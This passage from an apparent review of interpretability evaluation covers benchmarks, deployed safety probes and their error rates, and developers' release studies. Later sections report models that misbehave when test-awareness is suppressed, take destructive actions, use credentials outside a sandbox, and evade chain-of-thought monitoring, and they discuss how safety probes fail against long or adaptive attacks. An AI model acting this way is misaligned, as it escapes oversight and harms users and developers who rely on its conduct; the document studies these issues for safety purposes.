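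Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should not change the model's output much. They make two separate exchanges for each pair of heads. One exchanges the weights that decide which tokens a head attends to (called KQ), and the other exchanges the weights that decide what the head passes on (OV). After each exchange, they measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is

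$$d(h_1, h_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1, h_2)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1, h_2)}\right)$$

A good grouping should put each head close to the others in its group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this. If *a* is a head's average distance to its own group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

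A head with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4 scores 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows the average scores for the five circuits that Haklay and colleagues tested this way.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Name task, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
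| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored much better than random ones, which suggests that the test measures something real about the heads' functions. Both systems scored between the published and random groups on every circuit, except for a tie on object colours. Results varied widely between runs, and the best run sometimes beat the experts. On acronyms, for example, each system's best grouping scored 0.30. A researcher could use the test to choose the most coherent of several runs.

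Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. It checks only whether the right heads are grouped together, so an agent that grouped the name movers perfectly would get the same score even if it described them all as punctuation detectors. A harmless swap also doesn't prove that two heads have the same function, since neither head may affect the output much, or backup heads may have compensated for the damage. Swapping two heads that play the same role could also change the output if they are in different layers and need their input in different forms.

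Haklay and colleagues support the test partly by showing that groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts' published groupings. This held for four of the circuits, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.74. For the name task in Pythia-160M, which includes the disputed previous-token head, the correlation was only 0.03. The test might have failed there, or the published groupings might be wrong, and the comparison can't show which.

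### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Only one of the scores in MIB (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) comes from the model with a known circuit. The others come from ordinary models, for which the correct answer is unknown, so Mueller and colleagues measure how well a method's output predicts or reproduces what the model does. They tested four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Part of the test data is private, which makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

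One of the benchmark's two leaderboards ranks methods for finding circuits. For a circuit *C* in a model *N*, faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to a matched prompt, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the whole model does. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so that nobody can win by choosing a convenient size.

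Mueller and colleagues then summarise the results in two ways, because researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes. The circuit performance ratio is the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, and lower is better. A circuit that prefers the right answer twice as strongly as the model does improves the ratio but worsens the distance. The ratio is more useful for finding which parts help the model answer correctly, while the distance is more useful for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the parts that work against the right answer.

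Random circuits had distances of about 0.7, and the best methods brought the distance down to between 0.01 and 0.03 on the name task in all four models. Results were worse on school science questions, and the best distance for Llama on the more difficult set was 0.18. A version of attribution patching did best on average. Exact patching, which had done worse than chance on the planted circuit, came first on GPT-2 small with a distance of 0.02 but reached only 0.49 on the name task in Qwen-2.5. For this method at least, performance on a planted circuit was a poor guide to performance on an ordinary model.

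The benchmark's rules also favour some methods. MIB replaces everything outside a circuit with activations from a matched prompt. On GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a distance of 0.03 when it used the same kind of replacement, but 0.29 when it used average activations. On the known circuit, the version with averages did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73). Miller and colleagues showed that faithfulness scores depend on such choices. Using the same choices for every method makes the comparison fair, but different choices could change which method wins.

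The other leaderboard ranks methods for finding where a model holds a piece of information. For example, the hypothesis might be that a model answers a multiple-choice question by first working out the position of the right option and then looking up its letter. The method has to identify which part of an activation holds the position. MIB replaces that part with its value from another prompt and measures how often the answer changes as predicted. The table shows this percentage for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over its layers.

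| Part of the activation patched | Position of the right option | A city's country | Carrying the one in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by distributed alignment search | 77 | 58 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 53 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 58 | 50 | 38 |
| Everything | 46 | 47 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it trains its directions on the hypothesis itself. It is more surprising that SAE features did no better than neurons, which here are the individual numbers in the activation, because SAEs are meant to provide better units than these. A researcher who already has a concept in mind and examples to train on could have done as well without an SAE, but the results do not show that SAEs are useless.

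All the methods scored poorly at finding where the models store the carried one when adding numbers. Either the methods failed to find it, or the models don't add that way and there was nothing to find. Mueller and colleagues consider both possibilities, but the benchmark can't show which is correct.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The most successful methods either averaged the scores from several existing methods or dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data, but none was a clear winner. The method that dropped unstable connections had some of the lowest (best) distances, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching.

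Another team entered two methods for locating information, both of which added a non-linear step to distributed alignment search. In Llama, the methods raised the score for locating a city's country from 58% to 70%, and for its language from 63% to 72%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible method may learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the model, which is how complicated maps could get perfect scores on random networks. It is mildly reassuring that the simpler method did about as well as the other, but Arad and colleagues still call for more controls, because without them a higher place on this leaderboard may not mean a better explanation.

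Mueller and colleagues describe SAEBench as similar in concept to their own benchmark but narrower, since it evaluates only SAEs. Such a ranking can help someone who has decided to use an SAE choose a good one. Finding out whether a probe or a prompt would work better requires a benchmark that includes those methods too.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison on two tasks, detecting a concept in a text and making a model write about it. The main experiments cover 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models. The concepts came from existing labels for SAE features, and GPT-4o mini wrote example texts that contained them. Methods that needed training used 144 examples per concept.

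The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher rating than one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gives each response three marks of 0, 1 or 2, one each for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, which is zero if any of them is zero. A response that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the user's request for a recipe therefore scores zero.

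| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. Wu and colleagues developed ReFT-r1 for the paper. Difference in means subtracts the average activation for texts without a concept from the average for texts with it. It takes almost no training, and no other method detected concepts better.

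SAE features did badly at both tasks. In detection, much of the problem was their labels. When Wu and colleagues chose features using the training examples instead of the labels, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words scored 0.914, so most of the concepts must have been easy to recognise from the vocabulary. A score of 0.94 on this test doesn't show that a method can detect something absent from the text, such as an intention the model has not expressed.

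The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. This fits the earlier point that a probe can find a pattern the model does not use. It also means that a high score on one task is not evidence that a method will do well on the other.

Prompting steered the models best, and its lead was greater in the larger model. Its average score rose from about 0.71 in the two-billion-parameter model to 1.07 in the nine-billion-parameter one, while most other methods improved little or got worse. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and we can't tell from this experiment whether the trend continues in larger ones.

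Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the SAEs should have been tested better. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a particular tag and inactive on the rest. They then discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output and kept the best 50 matches. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA but still below prompting.

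This is good evidence that some SAE features can steer a model well and that poor labels hid this. But Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features that best matched a tag, whereas *AxBench* started with a fixed list of concepts. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that no feature matches it. Jørgensen and Hansen's approach also requires labelled data, and one of the main attractions of an SAE is that it does not need any. A user who has labelled examples could try ReFT-r1 or LoRA instead.

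### Finding the differences between two models

Finding something unexpected should suit SAEs better, because the user doesn't have to name a concept in advance. For instance, developers who update a model want to know what changed besides what they intended. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding such changes, both of which start with the answers that two models give to the same 1,000 prompts from real users.

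The simple method uses a language model to list the differences between each pair of answers, then groups similar differences and summarises each group. The other method passes the answers through a separate "reader" model with an SAE and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Each method produces hypotheses such as "Model A uses more tables". A language model then checks each hypothesis against answers to 500 new prompts, recording how often it applies (its frequency) and how often it identifies the right model when it applies (its accuracy).

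The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency across three pairs of models. Both found that the newer of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. The simple method described this as using tables to organise information, and the SAE method as using more "|" and "-" characters. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the change by counting. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's.

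In another pair, one model had learned to give risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the simple method showed that the model's answers had also become shorter, from an average of 496 tokens to 68. The SAE method detected some patterns specific to finance that the simple method missed, so someone with enough time could reasonably use both.

Neither method found the hidden behaviour in the last pair, where one model had learned to assume that the user was female. Both detected that this model's answers were shorter and worse, which were real side effects of the training. The assumption never appeared explicitly in its answers to these prompts, so neither method could find it from the text. Kempf and colleagues think a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it.

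Both methods are prompt-only tools with respect to the compared models, even though one uses an SAE, because they analyze only the models' answers. The experiment therefore shows that an SAE is not clearly better than a language model at analyzing text. It doesn't test whether an SAE trained on the compared models' own activations would reveal more.

### Usefulness and understanding

These results have sharpened a disagreement about how to judge interpretability research. Sharkey and colleagues, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. By this definition, when a researcher claims to understand a model, other people should be able to measure how well the researcher can use that understanding.

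Researchers can find out that they are wrong by testing a method on a measurable task. Earlier examples have shown how easily people accept a plausible story, such as a sensible label for an SAE feature or a circuit diagram that looks like an explanation. *AxBench* scored SAEs on such a task, and they did worse than a method that only subtracts one average from another. Kempf, Nanda and colleagues took the same approach to comparing models. If a simple method works as well, a user has little reason to choose the complicated one, however interesting its output is.

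A method has to be compared with a serious alternative. Kempf and colleagues improved the simple method before testing it, and it did well. If they had used a weak version, the SAE method might have looked like a breakthrough.

The main objection is that a test task can cover only what its designers thought to test. Sharkey and colleagues give examples of networks that solve problems in ways people did not expect. One small network learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, by using Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards. Some image classifiers recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them up. Such a classifier could get full marks on a set of photographs taken by anglers, and so could a tool judged only by whether it improved the score. But someone who knew about the fingers would expect the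 classifier to have trouble recognising a fish in the sea.

This matters most for behaviour that nobody can safely or easily test. A developer may worry about what a model would do in a situation that has never arisen, which past cases cannot show. The hidden assumption about the user's gender is a modest example, because a method judged only on differences in ordinary answers would get no credit for finding it.

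Success on one task does not carry over to another. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline for steering, because the developers trained the model to follow instructions. This doesn't matter to someone who just wants the model to write about baseball. An auditor has more reason to care, since a model that conceals something may not cooperate with a prompt. But in *AuditBench*, prompt-only tools did best even though the experimenters had trained the models to hide their behaviour.

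An explanation of a mechanism can be tested even when no benchmark for it exists. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work of explaining a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking the descriptions. MIB mostly tests how well methods find the parts, and the study by Haklay and colleagues tests descriptions of parts that someone else has found. A practical task depends on all three steps, so it can show that a tool fails without showing why. A team choosing a tool for a routine job can rely mainly on practical tasks with good baselines, but a team trying to improve a method also needs tests of the individual steps.

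When no existing task covers a question, researchers can design their own test by deriving a prediction from the explanation. For example, a researcher who thinks a classifier uses fingers to recognize fish can write down, before running it, that it will miss fish in open water and may label photographs of empty hands as fish. If it does neither, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, regardless of its benchmark score. This takes longer than running a standard test, and it requires a prediction that other explanations would not also make.

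## Interpretability in developers' monitoring and release assessments

AI developers use interpretability in two different ways. They run a probe on every conversation to flag, for example, requests for help with a cyberattack. They also have specialists study a model once, before its release, to find out why it behaves as it does in safety tests. A developer can rely on a probe without knowing exactly what it responds to, as long as its error rates are low enough and stay that way. A release study supports a claim about how one model works, so it needs the same controls as any other explanation.

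### Building a detector and setting its threshold

To build a detector, a developer trains a probe on prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes training the probe offline, then using it to monitor requests or the model's behaviour in real time. Running the probe takes little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's defences against misuse, illustrates this with Google's open Gemma 3 models. A linear probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

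*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations at a middle layer for every token in the prompt. The simplest version gives each token a score, averages the scores, and raises an alert if the average exceeds a threshold.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so the choice of threshold depends on how much each error matters. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error rate on prompts they had not used for training. They gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the share of attacks missed, because attacks are very rare and they wanted to flag ordinary users only very rarely.

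They then measured the final error rates on a third set of prompts, the test set, because a threshold usually performs better on the data used to choose it. The held-out set contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, while the test set also included harmless questions about cybersecurity, very long prompts, and conversations that became malicious over several turns.

Kramár and colleagues also trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the held-out set. This helped a little, but the probe's design mattered much more. The median version of the simplest design had a weighted test error of 6.4%, compared with 2.5% for the best design.

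### When most alerts are false

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are real attacks, and a probe catches 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It catches 90 attacks and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. That makes about 1,090 alerts, of which only 8% are real. In general,

$$\text{share of alerts that are real} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

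where *π* is the base rate (the share of conversations that are attacks), *s* is the share of attacks the probe catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

A reviewer who treated every alert as proof of an attack would be wrong about 92% of the time. Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of alerts that are real attacks only from 8% to 9%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to 47%.

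These error rates are realistic. One Gemini probe, designed partly by an automated search, caught 90% of short attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on short ordinary prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments caught 91%, but its false-alarm rate was 0.7%. At the same base rate, it would produce about 7,000 false alarms per million conversations, and only 1.3% of its alerts would be for real attacks.

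The base rate also affects how to read a probe's score as a probability. Suppose a developer trains a probe on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, and in similar test data, nine in ten prompts that score 0.9 are attacks. If only one in 10,000 conversations with ordinary users is an attack, the same score would mean about a one in 1,100 chance of an attack. The developer can correct for this, but only with a reasonable estimate of how common attacks are.

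Low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested GPT-4o mini as a classifier, and it wrongly flagged seven of 1,000 harmless prompts (0.7%). With so few errors, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 1.4%, or roughly 3,400 to 14,400 false alarms per million conversations. Even if the model had flagged none of the 1,000 prompts, the true rate could still be 0.3%.

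The refusal rate also depends on who is using the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* sets each classifier's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. This makes the comparison between classifiers fair, but a company whose staff often ask about software vulnerabilities could see a much higher rate.

Developers can reduce false alarms by having a slower classifier check the probe's results. In the Gemini tests, the probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, although the uncertainty was large. Flash alone wrongly flagged 14% of short, harmless cybersecurity questions and missed 9% of short attacks. If Flash reviewed all 1,090 alerts in the example at those error rates, about 82 attacks and 141 false alarms would remain,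 so 37% of the remaining alerts would be real. The true figure could be lower, because Flash may well misclassify the same requests as the probe.

### Failures when conditions change

A detector can work well on the prompts its developers had in mind and fail on others. The table shows some results from Kramár and colleagues. The long prompts were mostly computer code, and the ordinary ones among them averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Except where noted, the probes were trained only on shorter prompts.

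| Detector | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, highest scores only | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
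| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash given instructions | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The linear probe looked usable on short prompts but missed nearly every attack in long ones, because a few high scores hardly change an average over so many tokens. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but this didn't solve the problem. Using only the highest scores caught every long attack but also raised an alert on 44% of ordinary long prompts, because a few of the hundreds of thousands of tokens will score highly by chance.

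The selected probe averages the scores within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It did nearly as well on long prompts as a probe trained on them, which took 22 times the resources to train. But it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, about twice as many as Flash missed, and 42% of a set of adversarial prompts, of which Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defences.

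Google DeepMind has used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. The figures above come from test sets, so they don't measure what share of live alerts are real.

Developers have to repeat such tests whenever the model changes. A probe fits one model's activations at one layer, and further training can alter those activations even if the definition of a cyberattack stays the same. Developers should also retest when the users change, such as when a chatbot becomes available inside a programming tool. Kramár and colleagues found that ordinary attention probes did very well on public datasets with similar training and test prompts, so a good public score would not have revealed the probes' problem with long prompts.

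Collecting new labels takes time, so researchers have looked for ways to detect problems without them. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) trains small probes on a safety classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each of its verdicts is to be wrong, then monitors those estimates for changes. In a simulation with the open classifier Llama Guard 3, this system detected all ten attack campaigns that the researchers added to the traffic. But the median attack rate at the first alarm was 11.5%, more than a thousand times the rate in the earlier example. The system could alert a developer to a large increase in attacks, but this result gives no reason to expect it to detect a rise from 100 attacks per million to 200.

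These warning systems need calibration too. Leong found that one test for changes in traffic raised false alarms 5.4 times as often on mixed production traffic, unless the developer recalibrated it on representative data. A method for adjusting thresholds after a change also failed silently for three of four classifiers.

After an update, developers need to measure both kinds of error again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests to Claude Fable 5.2 than to Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. The fall in blocks alone couldn't establish this, because a classifier that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests. (The classifiers need not be probes for this to apply.)

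### What Anthropic's release studies claim

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report its test results and safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, devotes more than 20 pages to studies of the model's internals. Specialists compared the model's internal representations at different stages of training and used probes and steering to investigate whether it recognised when it was being tested.

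According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features associated with tests became active when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features by steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. This is stronger evidence than a probe's output, because changing the activations changed the behaviour. The experiment suggests that some of the model's good test results depended on recognising the test. But even with the features suppressed, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, which gave Anthropic some reassurance.

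Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, notes that the evaluation-related features the researchers suppressed included one labelled "AI safety". Suppressing that feature might weaken the model's concern for safety as well as its suspicion that it is being tested, and either change could make it misbehave. Steering along the safety feature separately from the others would help distinguish these explanations. Steering just as strongly along unrelated features would show how much of the misbehaviour comes from disturbing the model in any way.

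For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic used SAE features, activation oracles and attribution graphs (diagrams of how features influence one another and the output). The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes results from another steering experiment, in which suppressing test awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers but had little effect on other tests.

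Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might cooperate with misuse more often in real use than in tests, or checking whether a request is a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. Zvi says it should not be very difficult to find out which is right. One way would be to see whether the same features are active during known cases of real misuse. If they are, the second explanation becomes more likely.

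Zvi also reports that steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, but had less effect on awareness it did not express. Researchers therefore can't assume the awareness is gone just because the model has stopped mentioning it. Anthropic reports that in some transcripts from the blackmail test where the model never mentioned being tested, a natural language autoencoder described an activation as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This tool often adds false details, so the description is better evidence that the activation was related to suspicion than that the model had this particular thought.

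### From one experiment to routine measurement

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also monitored activations on a large scale during training. *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of the card, describes an automated system that used SAE features for concepts such as deception, test awareness and cheating on tasks. The system regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged those in the top percentile. This threshold selects about one transcript in a hundred even if none contains deception, so people can use it to decide what to read first but not to estimate how common deception is.

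*Evaluation Awareness*, another part of the summary, reports that internal signs of test awareness appeared in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. It gives this breakdown for single turns:

| Signs of test awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the model's words only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The 29% figure for transcripts is compatible with the much lower figures for turns because a transcript can have several turns. If 6.8% of turns showed clear internal signs, independently of one another, about 30% of five-turn transcripts would contain at least one such turn.

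The breakdown also allows a rough check of the method, which should usually detect test awareness when the model writes that it may be in a test. Leaving out the unclear cases, the model wrote this in 1.1% of turns, but the activations showed clear signs of awareness in only about a quarter of those turns (0.3% of the total). The method may therefore miss a good deal of awareness, and 29% could be an underestimate. It could also raise false alarms when the model doesn't mention a test, as Devbunova's probe did with ordinary requests laid out like benchmark questions. This check can't detect those errors.

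According to the summary, Anthropic considered the 29% low enough, together with other evidence, to believe it had "a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's edge-case behavior". The internals study therefore helped Anthropic decide how far to trust its behavioural tests, but did not directly show that the model was safe.

Anthropic made a stronger claim about Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. It said its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. But features related to wrongdoing might also be active because the prompt contains a prohibition, even if the model does not apply it to its own actions. Researchers could test for this by comparing the same action with and without permission, keeping the rest of the prompt as similar as possible. They would also need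 to change the activations to find out whether the model's representation of wrongdoing affects its actions.

### How much the internals evidence counted

Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes Anthropic's judgement that alignment risk was "very low" but higher than before Mythos Preview. Alignment risk is the risk of serious harm from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the judgement from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to anything it found in the model's activations. The card's executive summary gives no results from analyses of the model's internals. Those analyses take up about four pages of a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is, which fits their role in the judgement about Mythos Preview.

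Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 keeps the risk at "low", as does the assessment of Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Help Net Security lists interpretability research among the evidence Anthropic uses for Mythos 5.2, along with training monitoring, internal transcripts and external testing.

Evidence from model internals could also matter a great deal in assessing Mythos 5.2. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mythos 5.2 may be safer than Mythos 5, or better at recognising this kind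 of test. Repeating the scenarios with test awareness suppressed would help show which, if the suppression also removed awareness that the model does not express.

Readers can't easily tell how bad a result from examining a model's internals would have to be to change a release decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi asks what results would have changed Anthropic's mind on biological and cyber risks. The same question applies to the 29% for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had published in advance what share it would consider too high, the measurement would have been a test the model could fail.

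*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a related criticism. It praises the card's honesty about its limits but argues that Anthropic underestimates test awareness. It also argues that many of the evaluators are language models from the same family as the model they judge, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The paper argues that some conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, but it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

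### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI puts more emphasis on a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, which can be read without access to activations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors complete records of the model's work inside the company, including its chain of thought, and uses a similar system for outside users whenever the model uses tools. The card's safety overview relies on behavioural tests and this monitoring, and cites no study of activations.

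The overview also reports that monitoring has become less reliable. GPT-6 Astra could control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI says it saw evasion mainly under such instructions, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But it concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. Interpretability could provide one if its error rates were well enough established.

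Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini gives unusually detailed evidence about probes, including their failures and how the researchers set thresholds. But it concerns harmful requests from users, not whether Gemini itself has hidden goals or recognises tests, so it can't serve the same purpose in a release decision as Anthropic's steering experiments.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an independent review, found that in the cards it compared, Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about comparisons between models and whether test questions had appeared in the training data. Such disclosures do not necessarily allow outsiders to check a claim about activations.

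### Who can check the results

Claude's weights are private, so someone who doubts that a feature represents test awareness can't run new prompts through the model and see when the feature is active. Simula found that some headline results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depended on internal testing systems, proprietary methods, large computing budgets, or model versions the public could not use, though it noted that such practices are common in the industry. For most results about a model's internals, readers have to trust the staff who ran the study and the controls they chose to report.

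Outside evaluators have more access. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as testers of that model. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic let outside evaluators test versions with and without harmlessness training. These arrangements let evaluators check a model's behaviour independently, but an evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers can't check what a feature represents.

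An evaluator may also receive a different version from the one the developer releases. Zvi reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released model. Behavioural results might carry over between similar versions, but results based on a model's internals, such as those from a probe, need rechecking after any further training.

Anyone with enough computing power can examine the activations of an open-weight model. Devbunova could therefore test whether a probe on Llama responded to layout, and Heap and colleagues could compare SAEs with ones trained on random networks. Such work can expose a weakness in a method that developers also use on private models, but it can't show whether a particular result on Claude or Gemini has the same weakness, because that depends on the model, the prompts and the exact features. To find out, an outside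 evaluator would need to choose new prompts and controls and see the resulting activations. The developer could run these experiments on its own computers and return the results without releasing the weights.

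## Documentation, evidence grades and formal standards

Readers who can't repeat an interpretability experiment depend on its documentation, and so do users who apply a downloaded method to a new model. Before relying on a method, users need to know what question it answers. A SHAP score, for example, is a feature's share of one prediction, not a forecast of what would happen if the feature changed. Users also need to know the method's assumptions and known failures, the models researchers have tested it on, and the settings that change its output. They need to know how much skill it requires too, because people can often produce an output long before they can interpret it. Most of this information exists for well-known methods, but users have to piece it together from the original paper and later papers that criticise it.

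### Cards for methods and for single explanations

In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) proposed a standard document for each feature-attribution method. They reviewed 33 evaluations and 25 papers that introduced methods, and chose ten attributes for the card to cover.

| Part of the card | Attributes |
|---|---|
| How the method works | Whether repeated runs agree; how much depends on the settings; whether the method needs the model's internals; how much computing it takes; how easily people can understand what a score means |
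| What the result responds to | Changes in the input; changes in the label; changes in the model |
| How people see the result | How many unnecessary features stand out; whether the visual emphasis matches the scores |

Integrated Gradients shows why settings belong on the card. The method multiplies the model's average sensitivity to a pixel by the difference between that pixel and a baseline. Many people use an all-black image as the baseline. Black pixels in an X-ray can be part of a fracture, but they don't differ from a black baseline, so they score zero however much the model relies on them. A hospital that buys software with this default baseline might never learn that the scores leave those pixels out.

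Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people, eight of whom had used attribution methods. All eight had chosen methods partly because earlier work used them. Saliency cards let participants compare methods on the attributes that mattered for their work. A computational biologist wanted as few highlighted features as possible, because colleagues had to read long protein sequences. A developer of attribution methods wanted to see every relevant feature to avoid missing a misleading one, so a single ranking of methods would not have suited both. The interviews don't show that the cards lead to better conclusions, because nobody checked how the chosen methods performed, and four of the nine participants came from the researchers' own professional network.

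Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, designed a similar card for medical devices. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, but the card is a research proposal and not an agency rule. One half describes the method, its intended users and the cases where it fails. The other half reports four tests in a fixed order:

1. Consistency: similar inputs get similar explanations.
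2. Plausibility: the explanation matches what experts would point to.
3. Fidelity: the explanation matches how the model works, which is faithfulness under another name.
4. Usefulness: the explanation helps doctors do the task.

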